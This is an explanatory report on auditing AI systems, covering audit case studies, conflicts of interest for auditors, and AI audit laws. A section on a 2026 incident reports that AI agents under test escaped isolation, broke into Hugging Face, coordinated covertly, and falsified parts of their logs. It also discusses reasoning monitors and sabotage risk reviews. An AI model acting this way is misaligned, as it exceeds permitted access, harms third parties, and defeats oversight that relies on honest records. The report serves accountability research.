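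Mökander and Floridi aimed to describe the difficulties of auditing. They did not measure whether AstraZeneca's systems behaved better afterwards, and a review of procedures alone could not have shown whether they did.

### The pymetrics audit

Employers used pymetrics' software to screen job applicants by how they played a set of online games. The company claimed that it tested each model for bias and released only models that met the four-fifths rule. In a 2020 audit, described in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined the source code and data to check this claim.

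The auditors found that pymetrics' code applied the rule correctly to the sex, race and ethnic groups that US regulators recognise, and that it did not use those characteristics to train the models. When they supplied deliberately biased data, the software either corrected for the bias or failed to produce a model that passed. Two employees also had to complete a checklist before each release. The auditors found that the company's method for filling in missing game results affected some groups more than others, but this did not change which models passed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

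To protect their independence, the auditors kept their tests secret from pymetrics, published the contract and reserved the right to publish the results whatever they were. The contract with Northeastern University, where the auditors worked, set a price of $104,465 and made the last third payable within 30 days of completion. Wilson and colleagues write that all payments came up front and did not depend on the outcome. Both accounts can be true if pymetrics paid early. The timing matters because a client that still owes money has some leverage over its auditor.

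The audit's narrow scope is a bigger limitation than the fee. The auditors did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, or whether the models treated groups such as Black women fairly. A later study of more than four million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics found "clear racial disparities in applicant outcomes" (reported by Fortune, 2026).

The later finding does not prove the audit wrong, because Wilson and colleagues checked how pymetrics tested its models before release in 2020, and real applicants may differ from the people in the test data. The four-fifths rule also tolerates some disparity. But an employer that read only the word "passed" could easily have believed that the audit covered outcomes for its own applicants. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, examined early audits of hiring algorithms and concluded that auditing alone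 will not produce accountability.

### What stops findings from having an effect

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people in industry who worked to make AI systems fairer or safer. They described organizational obstacles more than problems with testing methods. The most common were that nobody was accountable for results, decision makers poorly understood how the work would affect performance, and incentives discouraged it. Companies also tended to act only under outside pressure.

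These obstacles reinforce each other. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to treat an auditor's finding as a delay. If no named manager has to respond to the finding, the engineer can usually put it off until after the launch. At a workshop Rakova and colleagues held on their early results, participants recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a product. They also wanted to coordinate internal efforts with external pressure, since an internal critic can use a newspaper story to get managers to listen.

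Twitter staff had tested the company's image-cropping model before its release, but the rigorous analysis and the decision to change the product came after users complained in public.

The 2024 interviews also suggest that audits tend to lack a measure of success. A company that counts completed audits can report steady progress without knowing whether its systems cause less harm. It would be more useful to record what the company did about each finding and repeat the failed test some months later.

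The accounting studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to better fraud prevention but don't show that one causes the other. Counts of misconduct are also hard to interpret, because an effective audit function uncovers cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden. A company with many similar products could better estimate the effect of audits by auditing the products in random order and comparing those already audited with those still waiting. None of the cases described here did this.

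Both interview studies predate AI agents that could do long tasks unsupervised. A company that ignored a warning then usually risked releasing a flawed product, but by 2026 a system could do serious damage while its developer was still testing it.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The internal investigation that followed was a response to a failure rather than a planned audit, but it raised the same questions about what the company knew and what it would change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the outside investigators' report give the following dates.

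| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; those in charge are unaware of the message board |
| 8 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
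| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 29 July – 16 August | Outside investigators make three visits to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

The first warning came about six weeks before the break-in but did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

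The company also found a gap in its monitoring. It already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says that its current software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then improved the software using what it learned from the incident. An internal auditor could have found the gap without any knowledge of hacking, by comparing a list of the company's tests with a list of the systems it monitored.

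OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever a sufficiently capable model can use tools during trial-and-error training or testing. It is also writing clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This resembles the veto that practitioners had asked for in 2021, though OpenAI acted only in response to a break-in at another company.

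METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has three authors, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

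The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. They also checked records and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Auditors who rely on an agent's own logs therefore risk using evidence that the agent has altered.

METR took no fee but used OpenAI's models for free, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty word for word. The investigators say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

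They also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. This risk gives even unpaid auditors a reason to be tactful if they depend on invitations.

The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI's own account of why its staff missed the warning and whether the new safeguards work. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigators of such incidents to have the power to run every model involved, interview staff, see complete records and search the training data for similar behaviour.

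## Can an organisation be trusted to audit itself?

Critics of internal auditing think that a company's account of its own failures, such as OpenAI's after the Hugging Face break-in, deserves limited trust, even if the people who write it are honest.

Critics' objection to internal audits applies even when the auditors are honest. An internal auditor relies for salary and promotion on the company whose product may need to be delayed. Managers influence which products the auditor examines and which questions are in scope, so they can keep the worst product out of an audit without altering any results. They also decide who reads the report. If a company audits ten products and two fail, it can publish only the eight passes. Readers would then have accurate results for those eight products but know little about the company as a whole.

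A company that controls publication can also commission audits mainly for its reputation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that create an impression of accountability without supporting actual accountability.

### What surveys of auditing found

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022. They also examined audits by journalists, campaigners, government bodies, law firms, consultancies and companies, looking for consequences such as a fine or a withdrawn product. Journalists' audits had the most impact, while the effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear. The comparison favours journalists somewhat, because it covered two of the most prominent outlets and because companies rarely publish what their own auditors achieve.

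The paper warns that internal auditors can face retaliation and censorship, and may have to define an audit's scope so narrowly that the results mean little. But Birhane and colleagues concluded that an audit's goal, target, design and communication can matter much more than whether the auditor is internal or external.

HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its assessments and set the audit's scope itself. It then required readers of the report to accept a non-disclosure agreement, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced changes only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

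For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing. They received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit, and interviewed leaders in the field. Eighty per cent of the auditors had recommended changes that nobody implemented. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 said that the audited organisations would not commit to fixing problems within a set time. Only four of the 43 asked for documentation linked to any audit results.

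The 80% figure shows that rejection is common, but not how often it happens to each auditor. An auditor who made 50 recommendations and had one rejected counts the same as one whom managers always ignored. The figure also combines in-house auditors with outsiders.

In-house auditors did have one clear advantage. None reported lacking access to data or technical parts of a system, compared with 58% of contractors and 50% of independent auditors. These percentages are rough, since only 12 respondents were in-house auditors and 11 were independent. Insiders can also stop a product. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, as the press reported in 2018.

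### Departures at Google, Twitter and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the 2020 paper that proposed SMACTR, jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020, after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and its authors had submitted it too late for proper review.

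Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had violated its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The two departures show how much power a company has over its internal critics. Google controlled both whether the team could publish its research and whether its leaders kept their jobs. Neither departure followed an internal audit of a product, so these cases do not show that Google punished an auditor for a finding.

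Twitter's ethics team, which had worked on the cropping audit, lost nearly all its members in November 2022, when Elon Musk cut about half the company's workforce shortly after buying it. He said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Nothing suggests that the team's findings prompted the cuts. But a company that cuts its audit team for purely financial reasons still loses the people who would have followed up on old findings.

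David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

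Robinson's account is one person's view, and writing safety reports is different from auditing independently. But he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, an audit department would not solve the problem by itself, because managers in a hurry could treat its reports as just another task to finish before launch.

### Outside auditors can depend on the client too

Hiring an outside auditor does not remove the conflict of interest. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, cites a clear precedent for auditors being compromised because the organisation they audited selected, paid or employed them. Some of the best evidence of this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat.

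Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, and often paid them less than a proper audit would have cost.

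Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
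| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | An unannounced 20% sample |
| Pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

For the repeat measurements, or back-checks, staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places in a plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the experiment, they also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in smokestack gas, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

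The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the system itself rather than from selecting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

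#### What a company could copy

A company has to pay its internal auditors, but it can keep product managers from controlling the auditors' pay and assignments. The board's audit committee could set auditors' pay and rule out bonuses tied to launches. The chief audit executive could assign qualified auditors to products at random, and a separate team could repeat a random fifth of the tests.

Even if each audit has only a 20% chance of a back-check, independent of the others, an auditor who shades the results of ten audits has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked. A back-check helps only if the second team can recognise the fault, so back-checks suit measurements and records better than ethical judgements. Two teams can measure the same smokestack or rerun the same software test, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a product is fair enough to release.

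Duflo and colleagues tested these measures as a package, so their experiment cannot show which one a company needs most. Reported pollution did jump when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this measure had its own effect, but they did not randomise its timing separately.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. A company could make its auditors more truthful without improving its products if its board did nothing with the audit reports.

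### What insiders can see

Defenders of internal auditing reply that independence is of limited use to an auditor who cannot examine the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal calculations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how people built and used the system, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

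Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but they are much weaker at showing that there is no fault, since nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers given to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish the two groups at all. If they do not, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not adapt its answers to users' politics.

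Further training can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. For instance, a model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime may explain it after training on a few new examples. Auditors can also see from internal test results which questions nobody has asked yet.

These advantages come from access, which outsiders can have too. Casper and colleagues suggest letting outside auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or work in the same kind of secure room that a developer could offer its internal auditors. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sensitive sites. Insiders' access is therefore a good reason to involve them in audits, though a weak one for excluding everyone else.

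### Combining inside knowledge with outside review

Anthropic combined internal and external review in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside organisation, and Anthropic released both reviews with it.

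METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR saw drafts with and without the passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. METR could therefore judge both the argument and the withheld passages, which ordinary readers could not see. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

The practice continued with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic revised its report, and METR (2026) reviewed the new version, promising another review if the public text changed in any way that affected its opinions. That promise makes it harder for a company to alter a report after obtaining a favourable review. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report, on the risk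 from models that automate AI research.

This arrangement is stronger than an internal report alone, but Anthropic still wrote the argument and supplied the material. METR could find weak reasoning or an unjustified redaction, but it was less likely to find a problem that Anthropic had missed or had not disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences explicit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

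The paper recommends level 1 of its scale for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Each audit conclusion would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Some of its authors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies and could benefit from greater demand for audits. The scale is still a useful warning, because it implies that even the best current audit cannot rule out deliberate deception.

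### How well the safeguards work

Reporting to the board helps auditors when a manager wants to suppress a finding, but it can also make the people they audit less willing to cooperate. *Who Audits the Auditors?* quotes an internal audit lead at a social media company who said the risk and compliance department was both the safest and the worst place for an audit team, because "everybody hates working with" it. Reporting to the board also achieves little if the directors want the system released as much as the managers do.

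#### Budgets and dismissal

A company can require the board's consent before anyone dismisses the chief audit executive or cuts the audit budget. This protects the executive from an angry manager, though junior auditors also need protection from poor reviews and unwanted transfers. A consent rule would not have saved Twitter's ethics team, because Musk had become the company's sole director before the layoffs. Protection that survives a change of owner has to come from outside the company's rules, for instance a contract or a law.

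#### Publication

Publishing an audit lets outsiders challenge its findings and makes them harder for a company to ignore. It also seems to improve the auditor's standing. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to name the best auditors in the field, every individual named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit.

A company gains much less credibility from its audits if it can choose what to publish after seeing the results. It should commit beforehand to publishing each audit's scope, method and main findings, along with a list of the products it has not audited. Security details can stay private if an outside reviewer confirms that the company had good reason to withhold them, as METR did for Anthropic. Even then, auditors may write more cautiously if they expect the public to read their report.

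#### Whistleblowing

A whistleblower channel can reveal problems that an audit's scope left out. An engineer may know that a team has hidden a failed test or shown the auditors an unusually safe version of a model. If such reports go to the internal auditors, as Schuett suggested, the auditors can check them against records, so the company does not have to rely on an accusation alone. The channel should also accept anonymous reports and tell whistleblowers what happened after they reported.

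Employees also need a lawful way to reach a regulator. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave US authorities and journalists internal documents, including the company's research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. Facebook said that reports had mischaracterised the research. Outsiders could not have examined the dispute without the documents.

Companies also have legitimate secrets, and it can be hard to tell a leak from a warning. *Bot Mutiny* mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Those reports do not establish that the three were whistleblowers. A written policy on which concerns employees may take to which outside bodies would make such cases easier to judge. Fewer than 40% of the auditors surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said that they assess protections for whistleblowers.

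#### Outside review of the audit

Outside reviewers can repeat some of the tests, read the working papers and ask what the auditors were not allowed to examine. IIA standards require internal audit functions to have an external assessment at least once every five years. That schedule may be enough for checking procedures, but several generations of AI models can appear between assessments, so a frontier developer would also need checks on individual audits.

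The reviewers need independence too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also recommend standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures resemble parts of the Gujarat experiment, but nobody has yet tested them on AI audits in a comparable way.

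### Fear of written findings

All these safeguards assume that auditors write down what they find. Some companies would rather they did not, because a report describing a known fault could help someone sue. Meredith Whittaker, then at the research group AI Now Institute, said in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* that lawyers would block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm". Another interviewee said that companies avoided investigating their data because they would then have to fix what they found.

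If the audit goes ahead anyway, the auditor may report the worst findings by telephone or describe a serious fault as an opportunity for improvement. The board then gets a milder account, and a later investigator may find no record at all. Companies can also run an audit through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep it out of court. Birhane and colleagues struggled to identify the effects of one law firm's audits because the firm markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential".

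Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for good-faith audits, designed to avoid leaving a gap in liability. If the protection covered every finding, a company could learn that its product was hurting people and keep the evidence from them. A narrower rule could credit a company for finding a fault and fixing it promptly, while still letting injured people use any finding the company had ignored.

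## What do laws and standards require?

A company that audits itself by choice can narrow the audit, keep the results private or stop auditing. Laws can limit those choices. They may require a company to assess its own system, name someone responsible for it, hire an outside auditor or publish information. Many laws require more than one of these.

| Rule | Main demands | Who outside the company can demand answers | Consequence of failure |
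|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Self-assessment; written responsibilities | National authorities | Withdrawal from sale; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Named party to give the board assurance | European Commission | The code is voluntary, but breaches of the underlying law carry similar fines |
| EU Digital Services Act | Self-assessment, compliance head, outside audit, disclosure | European Commission | Fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
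| New York City's bias-audit law | Outside audit; disclosure | City consumer and worker protection department | $500 to $1,500 for most violations |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | State emergency office; attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Disclosure | State financial regulator; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
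| Colorado's 2026 law | Notice and explanation to individuals | Attorney general | Penalties under consumer protection law |
| White House accord | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Nobody with legal power | None in law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal audit; management review | Certification body, if the company wants a certificate | Loss of the certificate |

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

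Most duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. A company that develops such a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a provider that wants to sell CV-scoring software in the EU to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, risk management and incident reporting. The system must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff in each area. If the software later rejects applicants unfairly, an investigator should be able to use the framework to find out whose job it was to prevent that.

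The provider then assesses the software under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to see whether the software meets the Act's requirements. It also checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation. If all these checks succeed, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years.

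No outsider has to examine the CV software before it goes on sale. Annex VI also does not require the provider's checkers to be separate from its builders, so a provider could complete the procedure without any independent check. The Act does require an outside assessment for certain biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied recognised standards, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through whatever outside checks those products already need.

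The deployer also has duties. An employer that uses the CV software must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the software, and a rejected applicant can ask it to explain the software's role in the decision. Public bodies, and lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authorities of the results.

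These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. There is therefore no enforcement record yet, and nobody knows how honestly providers will assess themselves. Authorities will be able to demand the documentation and order a product off the market, but they will first need a reason to investigate.

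### Someone who has to assure the board

Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to define who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them and who provides assurance that the company handles them adequately. Under the code, a chief audit executive or head of internal audit could provide that assurance.

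Gomez and colleagues point out that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the code lets the company decide how to organise the work. A signatory could build the kind of audit function Schuett recommends or rely partly on an outside firm. The code comes closer to requiring a corporate internal audit than the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do, though a small team with a suitable title might formally satisfy it.

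The person who provides assurance answers to the board, which is inside the company. The company also has to answer to the European Commission's AI Office, which receives safety frameworks and model reports from companies that signed the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law, whether or not they signed.

### Inside and outside checks together

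The EU's Digital Services Act makes all four kinds of demand. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess whether their services, including their algorithms, contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and then take steps to reduce those risks. They must also assess a new feature before launching it if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

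The company needs a compliance department that is independent of its operations. The head of that department reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. An outside auditor examines the company's compliance at least once a year and gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative.

If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify refusing them and say what it will do instead. It must later publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its response, apart from confidential passages. Many of the auditors Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed wanted a commitment of this kind.

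The law also addresses conflicts of interest. The auditor cannot have sold the company related services in the previous year, must promise not to sell them any in the following year, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must change auditors after ten consecutive years. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Factories in Gujarat did the same, and a stricter limit of three years did not prevent false reports there.

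The Commission must make its own case before it can penalise a platform that has received a negative audit opinion. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertisement archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to punish a large platform, but it is not evidence that the audits have changed how platforms behave.

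### New York City's ban on internal auditors

New York City, unlike the EU, requires independent audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer cannot use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has been audited within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

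The city's rules bar people from carrying out the required audit if they helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. This excludes internal auditors, even those who are independent of the product team, but the employer can pay a consultancy to do the audit.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. The federal guidelines generally do not require the combined ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.40 can publish it and keep using the tool, although the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue under discrimination law.

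Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools. The law also covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer that concludes its recruiters have the final say can skip the audit, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is right. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report may mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law did not require a report.

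New York City did little to check whether companies complied with Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

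The city's experience suggests that barring insiders from conducting audits does not make an audit law effective. An employer that ignores the law runs a small risk of a modest fine, while one that complies must publish figures that might help someone sue it. To change that incentive, the city would need to inspect employers without waiting for complaints and define the covered tools clearly enough that employers could not exempt themselves.

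### State laws on outside audits of AI developers

Three states passed laws in 2026 about outside auditors of AI. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws. It comes from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave lawmakers information and advice on some of the bills.

Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access, record retention and publication of the results. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their internal governance, and update it every year. The audit therefore lets outsiders check what a developer says about its own controls.

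California and Virginia have focused on who should do the audits. California's AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, while SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups to develop standards for audit organisations. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. These measures matter for Illinois too, because unless someone decides which auditors are competent, a developer could satisfy an audit requirement by finding a lenient auditor.

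The Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors to large accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a set of accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts, which shows that reputation is a limited safeguard.

### Disclosure laws

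SB 53, California's main law on frontier developers, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they use outside evaluators, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. It does not require an outside audit. These developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

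*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Frontier developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and publish evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. Lawmakers can later use the evidence to write better rules. The report says that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports, and that it needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

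SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into enforceable ones. If a developer's published framework commits it to a test before release and it skips that test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer wrote the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The internal auditors Raji and colleagues describe face the same weakness when they check a product against its maker's own principles. The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is also small relative to their revenue.

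New York State's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Colorado has moved from requiring assessments towards requiring disclosure. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments for systems that make important decisions about people. After delaying that law, legislators replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, a company that uses automated technology in a decision such as one about a job or a loan must tell the person about it. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the technology's role and offer a way to correct wrong data and obtain human review.

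This gives a rejected applicant more than an unpublished impact assessment would, but it does less about harms that individuals cannot see. An applicant may receive a reasonable explanation of one rejection without learning that the software rejects women twice as often as men, and the new law no longer requires the company to look for such patterns.

### The White House accord

Federal law has no equivalent of these rules for frontier developers. The nearest thing is a two-page voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX.

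Tech companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits" in a frontier AI safety accord with President Trump, but the accord gave no dates. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes much of its text. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on the first deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

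| Commitment in September | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 |
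| An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee to receive reports from the control teams and from internal and external auditors | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The four layers resemble the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added, and they would give boards a source of information other than senior managers. But the December deadline for the internal team is easier to meet than the commitment the companies made in September. They promised a team that would check whether controls work, which is close to an auditor's job. The deadline calls for a team that monitors model safety, which could be an existing safety department that reports to the chief executive. A company would need to do more than meet the deadline to give the board committee the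 reports from internal auditors that the accord mentions.

The deadline for companies to hire auditors falls a month before the deadline for their minimum standards, so an auditor may start work without settled criteria. The companies will write those standards themselves, although they have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared ones. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee that meets in January may have no outside findings to discuss.

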